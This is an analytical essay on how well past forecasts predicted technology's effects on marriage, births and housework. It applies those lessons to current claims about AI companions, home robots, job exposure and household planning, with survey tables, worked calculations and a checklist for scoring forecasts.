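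- Forecasters changed one thing and assumed people would otherwise behave as before. Supporters expected the pill to prevent the pregnancies unmarried women were already having, but the share of white girls with sexual experience by 16 then rose from 14% to 33%.
- They imagined the wrong users. The pill was supposed to slow population growth in poor countries, yet in 1967 fewer than 1% of women of childbearing age outside the United States took it.
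- Laws changed at the same time. Young American women gained legal access to the pill and to abortion within a few years of each other, and economists still disagree about which one delayed marriage.
- People spent freed time on something else. Housewives in 1965 spent less time on food, cleaning and clothes than in the 1920s, but other work at home took up nearly all of the saving.
- Effects differed by education or marital status. Robots lowered births to married women and raised births to unmarried women, so total births hardly moved.

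### Inventions

Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of 100 innovations is the best-known test of forecasting which machines will exist, which might seem easier than forecasting what they will do to families. For Richard Albright's review, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, a panel rated each forecast and judged fewer than half to be good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, but no more than 50% were correct in any other field.

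*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight experts scored each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 ("Okay") or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives.

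This is a strict test. If seven experts score a forecast 2 and one scores it 3 ("Not Yet"), the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. His best evidence is a second list of "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range reaches about 83%, so the items on the main list should have been likelier still. But many of the forecasts were vague, and nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same list, so we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener did worse than their contemporaries would have.

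*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a broader review, gives a lower figure. It covers forecasts for ten or more years ahead from 16 reports, including Kahn and Wiener's. Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late.

| Mullins's results | Successes | Forecasts checked | Share |
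|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 152 | 435 | 35% |
| Population | 56 | 135 | 41% |
| Technology | 47 | 128 | 37% |
| Economy | 17 | 91 | 19% |

Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, against 16% for those that relied on expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, so the gap may reflect that report more than experts in general. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than ten-year ones. Mullins couldn't verify 43% of the forecasts that had looked specific enough to check, so it isn't unusual that about a third of the family forecasts couldn't be scored.

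Famous futurists seem to do much worse. The programmer Dan Luu graded several and gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. He found Toffler mostly too vague to score, and thought he tended to call a trend important just as it was about to stop. But Luu grades harshly. Kurzweil's admirers claim 86% for the same list of predictions, so a score may depend as much on the scorer as on the forecaster.

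The family forecasts had an advantage over Kahn and Wiener's because they all concerned technologies that did arrive. If 45% of expected inventions appear, and 29% of forecasts about their effects on the family then come true, about 13% of family forecasts about machines not yet invented would come true in the way intended. This is only an illustration, because neither percentage comes from a random sample.

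### Births

Demographers have good data, but they have to guess what couples will want. The economist Joseph Davis presented *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s* in 1960 and published it in 1961. He expected births in the 1960s to exceed the 40.5 million of the 1950s, for three reasons. He saw "no sign" that Americans' preference for marriage, and for marrying early, would weaken soon. He also expected the number of women in their most fertile years to grow by more than a fifth, and he thought a severe depression was unlikely.

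The official counts in *Live Births, Deaths, Infant Deaths, and Maternal Deaths* add up to 38.8 million births for 1960 to 1969, so Davis's forecast was too high by at least 1.7 million. His reasons mostly held. There was no depression, and the women did reach childbearing age. Annual marriages rose from 1.5 million in 1960 to 2.2 million in 1970, according to *Live Births, Deaths, Marriages, and Divorces*, and the median age of brides rose by only half a year. But married couples had fewer children. Davis had warned that nobody could safely forecast the fertility rate, but he thought it reasonable to expect more births than in the 1950s.

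Other forecasts did worse. The highest official projection, from 1958, put births at 52.7 million for the ten years to mid-1970, more than a third too many. Projecting the increase from the 1940s to the 1950s forward another decade would have given 49 million for the 1960s. Assuming no change from the 1950s would have given 40.5 million, closer to the actual number than either.

Davis also noted that births in the 1950s had exceeded even the highest official projection made in 1950 by 5%. Demographers forecast too few births before the baby boom's peak and too many after it, both times because they expected recent behaviour to last.

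His forecast for people already born was very accurate. He expected about 167.5 million Americans over the age of ten in 1970, and that year's census count was within about 1% of that.

Forecasting methods have improved since then, but they still have trouble with turning points. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 144 countries and territories. Each model was given only the data up to 1995, 2000 or 2006, and its forecasts were compared with the next fifteen years. The model behind the United Nations projections had a typical error of 0.17 children per woman, or about 9%. The error was about 13% for extending each country's recent trend and about 8% for a small neural network. The researchers already knew what had happened, which probably makes every model look a little more accurate than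 it would have been at the time.

The UN model was too high where fertility was already below 1.5, by 0.12 children per woman on average in the last five years of the forecasts, because it projects a recovery. Such recoveries rarely last. In 60 cases fertility started below 1.5 and was higher fifteen years later, but in 51 of them it has since fallen back below 1.5. In 2006 all the leading models forecast a rise in South Korea, where fertility then fell below one child per woman.

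An error of 0.17 children is much larger than most of the technology effects in the case studies. In Vidart's model, electricity lowered fertility by about 0.05 children per woman between 1900 and 1940, and the census estimate for work at home is an increase of about 0.03. A forecaster could predict either effect exactly and still be unable to detect it in the national birth rate.

Predicting which people will have a child is hard too. In a contest described in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch adults would have a baby between 2021 and 2023. The best model using survey answers identified 66% of those who did, and 91% of the people it picked had one. The best model using government records on about 6 million people identified 64%, but only 55% of its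 picks were right. A fine-tuned language model did no better than older methods.

Most of the survey models predicted less accurately than a simple model that used only people's own stated plans for children. Luck also limits how accurate any model can be, because couples trying for a baby may take one month or thirty to conceive. The researchers' simulations suggest that the best models are still well short of that limit. Another test, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026), covers nearly 500 outcomes, including education, money and relationships.

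### Social trends

In May 2020 a group led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann invited social scientists to forecast twelve measures of American society month by month for a year. The measures covered life satisfaction, mood on social media, support for the two main parties, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) compared forecasts from the 86 teams of social scientists with those from 802 members of the public and three simple methods: the past average, a random walk (which starts from the latest value and adds random changes), and a straight-line trend.

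On average, the scientists were no more accurate than the public. They beat all three simple methods on only one of the twelve measures. In a second tournament six months later, 120 teams with newer data beat all three on five.

Teams did better if they used past data, kept their models simple, had published on the subject or had entered forecasting contests before. How confident they were made no difference. These traits explained about 4% of the variation in accuracy, so using them to choose forecasters would help only a little.

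The tournaments took place in the first year of the pandemic, which upset many trends. The experts might have done better in a calmer year, but so might the simple methods. None of the measures was about family behaviour. The closest was the stereotype linking men with careers and women with family, which changes slowly and was among the easiest to forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a contest about longer-term risks such as war and pandemics. It found that on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, specialists were about as accurate as superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier forecasting contests.

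### Forecasts by AI models

AI systems have caught up with superforecasters on ordinary questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison involves some extrapolation.

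In a second test, ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems answered the same new questions. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

These questions mostly ask whether something will happen. Forecasting a second-order effect also requires estimating what would have happened without the technology. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best humans.

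Even a good conditional forecast may not identify a cause. In the 1960s, someone could have correctly forecast more working wives in states where more homes bought clothes dryers, because rising wages led to both. Alexander suggests asking an AI system for many conditional forecasts that hold wages and other influences fixed, a task that would take human forecasters far too long.

Language models also have trouble predicting changes in people's lives. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, gave models Americans' survey answers from 1986 to 2011 and asked them to predict the same people's answers in 2019. Larger models were much better at imitating opinions and many kinds of behaviour, but accuracy on this task improved slowly with size. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and today's leading systems are more capable.

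Causal forecasts are hard to test because history happens only once. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. At least one company already combines conditional forecasts into causal ones, but nobody has published a study of how well that works.

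## Judging forecasts about AI and the family

Current forecasts about AI and the family are as hard to test as those about earlier technologies. Few include a date, and most leave out how people would change the way they live in response. They describe how AI could affect families by keeping people company, doing housework, changing who earns what, and taking over planning and care.

### Companions

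On 15 July 2026 China began to enforce the first national rules for companion chatbots, which imitate a person and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Observers connected the rules with China's falling marriages and births. *China targets chatbot romances as population crisis deepens* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Wall Street Journal that officials disliked the idea of chatbots taking people "out of the marriage market". He asked whether we could imagine 15 million Chinese women having chatbot partners, and therefore no children, in three or four years.

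Officials haven't given births as a reason for China's rules on AI companions. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) mentions emotional dependency and young people's retreat from real relationships. In the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, the first article of the rules lists healthy development of the services, national security, the public interest and people's legal rights. The rules ban virtual partners only for minors, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, and minors in China are too young to marry. For adults, companies must not design a service to make users dependent on it or to replace their real relationships. Worry about births may still have influenced officials, but that is a guess.

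The rules affected adults anyway. Doubao (about 345 million monthly users) and Qwen (about 166 million) shut down their user-made characters for everyone, with ten days' notice.

Sheehan's 15 million would be about 9% of Chinese women in their twenties and thirties. If they would otherwise have had babies at the usual rate, China would lose about 700,000 births a year, out of 7.9 million in 2025. The real loss would be smaller, because women who prefer a chatbot would probably have had fewer children than average.

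China's marriage decline also began too early for chatbots to have started it. Marriage registrations more than halved between 2014 and 2024, to 6.1 million, according to *Young Chinese are turning to AI chatbots for friendship and love*, and companion apps boomed only in 2025. Registrations rose by about a tenth that year, after the government let couples register anywhere in the country.

China's AI boyfriend boom may already be fading. The Star's *Women are falling in love with AI. It's a problem for Beijing* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of two leading Chinese apps, Xingye and Maoxiang, had fallen about 95% from their peak. Some users may have moved to general chatbots such as DeepSeek, so downloads are a poor measure of how many people have an AI boyfriend.

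Elon Musk made the opposite forecast on X on 21 August 2025, predicting that AI would increase the birth rate, according to Telecomlive's *Elon Musk’s bizarre prediction for future*. He added "we're gonna program it that way", according to Futurism. His company xAI sells flirtatious AI companions, and he has said they will help people strengthen their real-world connections, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*.

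Musk predicted that a flirtatious chatbot would raise the birth rate, but he didn't say where, by how much or by when, and he didn't explain how it would lead to more babies. He also said the chatbot would be programmed to have this effect, which makes the forecast partly a plan. He can change what the chatbot says, but users still have to meet someone and want a child.

Estimates of how many Americans use AI for romance or friendship run from 1% to 19%, depending on whom the researchers asked and what they counted. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships* gives the lowest figure. ContentEngine's *Virtual Valentines* gives the highest, from a survey by Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute. The others come from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, and *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll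 and colleagues, 2026), which also cites a Gallup survey.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies | Adults under 40 | Has an AI friend | 1% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, May 2026 | Adults online | Romantic chat in the past six months | 2.4% |
| Gallup | Ages 18–28 | AI girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month | 10% |
| Willoughby and colleagues | Ages 18–30 with a partner | Often chats with an AI romantic companion | 15% |
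| Wheatley Institute | All adults | Has ever chatted with an AI romantic partner | 19% |

The 15% is probably too high. Willoughby and colleagues recruited from online panels that people join to take surveys, and 15% of their respondents described themselves as completely or mostly homosexual, far more than in national surveys. Such panels attract careless answers. In 2024 Pew reported that 12% of under-30s in one of these panels claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

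The same study weakens the idea that AI companions keep people single, because 17% of married respondents often chatted with one, compared with 13% of those who were dating. People with partners may be at least as likely to use AI companions as single people, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates*. Users were more likely to have unstable relationships, but the researchers say they can't tell whether the chatbots caused the instability or the instability led people to the chatbots.

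One forecast is easy to score. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median of 339 experts expected 15% of adults to use AI daily for companionship, emotional support or something similar by 2030, up from 6%, and 30% by 2040. In the Elon University survey, 27% of adults online had used AI for some personal purpose, and 36% of those used chatbots daily for any reason. So at most about 10% used AI daily for companionship in May 2026 (0.27 × 0.36), which is compatible with the forecast. But the forecast covers only how many people will use AI companions, not marriage or births.

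### Housework and home robots

Lehdonvirta, Hertog and colleagues (2023), in *The future(s) of unpaid work*, asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan how much of the time people spend on 17 household tasks could be automated. The experts gave their estimates, read one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise. On average they expected 27% of the time to be automatable in five years and 39% in ten.

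| Task | Time that could be automated in 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Laundry | 29% | 43% |
| Teaching a child | 27% | 40% |
| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |

British men's ten-year forecasts averaged 46% and British women's 38%. In Japan, men averaged slightly less than women, 35% against 38%. The researchers suggest that experience of housework may explain the difference. Only 52% of Japanese men aged 20 to 59 reported doing any housework, compared with 88% of British men, and the Japanese male experts saw little demand for costly machines. Forecasts varied much more between individual experts than between the sexes, with averages from 9% to 72%. Experts in corporate research labs and start-ups gave the lowest average of any profession, 35%.

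The experts answered in 2020 and 2021, so the five years covered by their shorter-term estimates have just passed. The estimates can't be scored as worded, because the question was what could be automated, and a machine that could do the laundry may never leave the laboratory. They can be tested if they are read as forecasts of hours saved. On that reading, the estimates for cooking, cleaning, dishes and laundry imply that American women's household work would have fallen by about a third, from 16 hours a week to about 11. In 2024 it was still about 16. A full check would use British and Japanese time diaries, but a saving that large in those countries alone would be surprising.

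Among home robots, only vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers have sold in large numbers. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid robot for the home, at $20,000 or $499 a month. In a demonstration for the Wall Street Journal, a person controlling Neo remotely took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

If a rented Neo eventually saved a household five hours a week, each hour saved would cost about $23 ($499 × 12 months / 260 hours), roughly what a cheap cleaner charges. Most households don't hire a cleaner, so the price would probably have to fall a long way before most rented a robot. Even then, families may spend the saved time on other housework, as Cowan found they did with earlier machines.

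### Jobs

Whether men's or women's work is more exposed depends on the kind of automation. *The distribution of technology induced job loss*, a study of the whole Norwegian population, found that men had a higher risk than women of losing their jobs to technology, and that the gap widened from 2003 to 2018, mainly because women were getting more education. The risk was also higher for people without a partner or children. If men at high risk marry less in future, some of them would have stayed single even without automation.

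Those figures predate chatbots, which are good at office work. In 2025 the International Labour Organization estimated that in rich countries 9.6% of women's jobs and 3.5% of men's fell in the group most exposed to generative AI. Many of these are clerical jobs. Exposure doesn't mean the job will disappear, and some exposed workers may become more productive and earn more.

If AI cuts women's pay relative to men's, it could raise the marriage rate, the reverse of what robots did in American factory towns. Marriages rose after import competition hit industries that mainly employed women. A forecast that AI will lead to more marriages could therefore prove correct because AI had made women poorer.

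The effect on pay would probably be small at first. If pay fell by a tenth in all the most exposed jobs, women's average pay would fall by about 1% and men's by about 0.35%. Women's full-time pay would then go from about 83% of men's to 82.5%. Pay losses would have to be much larger, or spread across many more jobs, to affect marriage nationally.

AI's effects on families could come quickly. The median expert in the panel expected workers to use generative AI in 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, while the median member of the public expected 10%. The weakest step in the reasoning is from using AI at work to losing pay, because the same figure could describe a secretary who is about to lose her job or one who now finishes early.

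### Planning and care

Daminger, a sociologist who studies household planning, notes that AI tools are already credited with the power to transform it. She expects slogans like "Plan without pain" to follow. No forecast of this kind seems to include a number.

In a 2019 study of 35 couples, Allison Daminger divided the mental work of running a household into anticipating needs, finding options, deciding, and checking that the job was done. Women did more of the anticipating and checking. A chatbot is good at finding options, such as five summer camps with places left, but someone has to notice in February that the children will need a camp. If AI helps mostly with the parts that couples already share, it could save time without changing who does most of the anticipating and checking.

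Planning is also hard to measure because time diaries record people's main activity, so a mother who plans the school run while cooking is recorded as cooking. The closest published measure is women's share of all household work, which was about 57% in the United States in 2024.

In the Elon University survey, 31% of those who used AI for personal purposes had used it to deal with major family issues. They make up about 8% of adults online. The survey doesn't show that they did any less to deal with those issues themselves.

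The experts in Britain and Japan thought that in ten years machines could take over 28% of the time spent on care, compared with 44% for housework. Most of their written doubts were about whether society would accept automated care. They worried about children's development and privacy, and one expected childcare to be the last thing people would let a machine do. Children may be more willing than their parents to accept machines. Xinhua reports a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people.

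### The claims, reworded

The table gives each claim a measure, a size and a date. The thresholds are arbitrary, but they are set before anyone knows the results. The trend column assumes each measure will change by as much as it did over an equally long past period.

| Claim | Latest figure (United States) | If the trend continues | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companions push marriages below 5 per 1,000 people by 2035 | 6.1 (2023) | 5.4 | Users marry less because of the chatbot |
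| AI raises the total fertility rate above 1.6 by 2045 | 1.6 (2024) | about 1.2 | Users meet someone and want a child |
| Automation cuts women's household work to 12 hours a week by 2031 | 16 (2024) | about 16 | Households buy the machines and do less |
| AI cuts women's full-time pay below 80% of men's by 2035, and marriages rise above 6.1 per 1,000 | 83% (2024) | about 84% | Exposed workers lose pay |
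| AI planning tools cut women's share of household work to half by 2035 | 57% (2024) | about 54% | Couples divide the work differently |

Musk's forecast gets the twenty-year rule because he gave no date. The claim about women's pay contains two forecasts, which need separate scores.

### A worked example: companions and the marriage rate in 2035

A simple calculation shows how large an effect the companion claim would need. The proportional fall in the marriage rate is roughly:

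Share of single adults who use companions heavily × drop in those users' yearly chance of marrying

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults who use companions heavily in 2035 | 2.4% | 30% |
| Drop in their chance of marrying that year | 10% | 33% |
| Fall in the marriage rate | 0.24% | 10% |
| Marriages per 1,000 people, down from 6.1 | 6.09 | 5.5 |
| Weddings lost a year, out of about 2 million | 5,000 | 200,000 |

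The 2.4% is today's figure for romantic chat, so the low case assumes that use doesn't grow. The 30% is twice the share that Willoughby and colleagues found among young people with partners, and it equals the expert panel's forecast for daily companionship of every kind in 2040. Neither of these comes from a survey of single adults. The best evidence about single adults is the Institute for Family Studies' finding that 7% of adults under 40 who were not married or cohabiting were open to a romance with AI.

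The predicted drops in the chance of marrying are guesses, because nobody has followed single people for years to see whether those who use chatbots are less likely to marry.

From 2000 to 2019 the marriage rate changed by an average of about 0.14 a year, though it moved by 0.4 in both 2018 and 2019. It fell by 1.0 in 2020, when the pandemic prevented many weddings, and rose by 0.9 in 2021. The low case is a change of 0.015, about a tenth of the 2000–2019 average and too small to notice in the national rate. A middle guess, in which 10% of single adults are heavy users and their marriage rate drops by 15%, gives a change of 0.09, which is also below that average.

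The high case is a fall of 0.6, more than four times the change in an ordinary year. But the rate fell from 6.8 in 2011 to 6.1 in 2023, and another twelve years like that would take it to 5.4 even if chatbots had no effect. A rate of 5.4 in 2035 would therefore fit both a forecast that blamed AI companions and one that simply extended the trend. The high case on top of the trend would bring the rate to about 4.9, which is why the threshold in the table is 5.

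There are reasons to think the high case overstates the effect even if its inputs are right:

- Heavy users may be less likely to marry anyway. If their chance was already half that of other single people, they would account for about 18% of weddings, not 30%, and the fall would be 6%.
- A wedding that doesn't happen this year can happen later. Someone with an 8% chance of marrying each year has an 81% chance of marrying within 20 years. Cutting the yearly chance by a third leaves 67%, which is a drop of 18%, not 33%.

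However, a marriage needs two willing people, so a fall in willingness among both men and women can compound. If AI companions made both 10% less willing to marry on average, and nobody replaced a partner who had lost interest, weddings would fall by 19% (1 − 0.9²). AI could also raise the marriage rate. In the Elon University survey, about four in ten people who used AI for personal purposes found it helpful with romantic or sexual problems. If such advice made a tenth of single adults 20% more likely to marry, the marriage rate would rise by 2%.

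The national rate is too coarse to settle this. A yearly survey that asked single people about chatbots and recorded who married would be much better, and it could start now. China's shutdown of custom characters might also help. It happened everywhere at once, so researchers can't compare places that lost the characters earlier with places that lost them later. They could instead compare provinces where many people used the characters with provinces where few did, much as Anelli and colleagues did with robots. The comparison would be imperfect because smaller apps kept running and ByteDance sent its Doubao users to its own companion app.

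### Does the old record apply?

The strongest reason to think AI is different is how quickly people adopt it. Electricity took forty years to reach most American homes, while the chatbot Doubao, launched in 2023, had 345 million monthly users by March 2026. Adoption is therefore a much smaller obstacle for chatbots than it was for kitchen machines or the pill, though it is still a large one for home robots.

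Leaving out the three old forecasts that misjudged adoption would raise the share of hits only from 29% to 33%, because most of the other misses came from misjudging how people would behave.

The older technologies saved time, prevented births or changed who had a job, but a chatbot can also give people advice. In the Elon University survey, 53% of those who used AI for personal purposes agreed that they turned to it for advice on difficult situations with other people. If chatbots nudge millions of users in the same direction, behaviour could change faster than it did with washing machines. This is the best argument for expecting larger effects than in the past, but there is no good evidence yet that chatbots change whether people marry or have children.

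AI also affects families in several ways at once, and these effects may cancel out, although people often take their number as a reason to expect a big change. Suppose each of the four channels independently moves births by 2% and is equally likely to raise or lower them. The chance that the effects cancel completely is three in eight, and the chance that all four push the same way is one in eight. Several effects at once would also make it harder to work out which one caused a change.

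It seems reasonable to start from the record of earlier technologies and adjust only the steps in the forecast where AI differs. For a chatbot, that means raising the odds that people will use it, but leaving the odds that they will change their family lives about the same until someone has measured such a change.

### A checklist for writing or judging a forecast

1. Find the published figure that would show the change, and give a place, a size and a date. "AI will transform relationships" has none of these.
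2. Write out every link in the causal chain and give each a probability, assuming the earlier links hold. Multiply them before deciding how confident to be.
3. Choose something to check within two years at the weakest link. For companions, that could be whether single people who use them go on fewer dates than similar people who don't.
4. Multiply the share of people affected by the change in their behaviour, and compare the result with an ordinary year's movement. If it is smaller, use a figure for the affected group instead of the whole country.
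5. Write down what "no change" and "the trend continues" would predict. If the forecast is no different from either, a correct result will say little about the forecaster.
6. Check who uses the technology and what they would have done without it. Many users of AI companions are already married.
7. Separate what a machine could do from what people will do with it, and say where any time or money it saves will go.
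8. Name other things that could move the figure in the same period, and the comparison that would tell them apart from AI.
9. Ask whether the forecaster sells the product or can change it.
10. Give a probability, and name the person who will score the forecast and the day they will do it.
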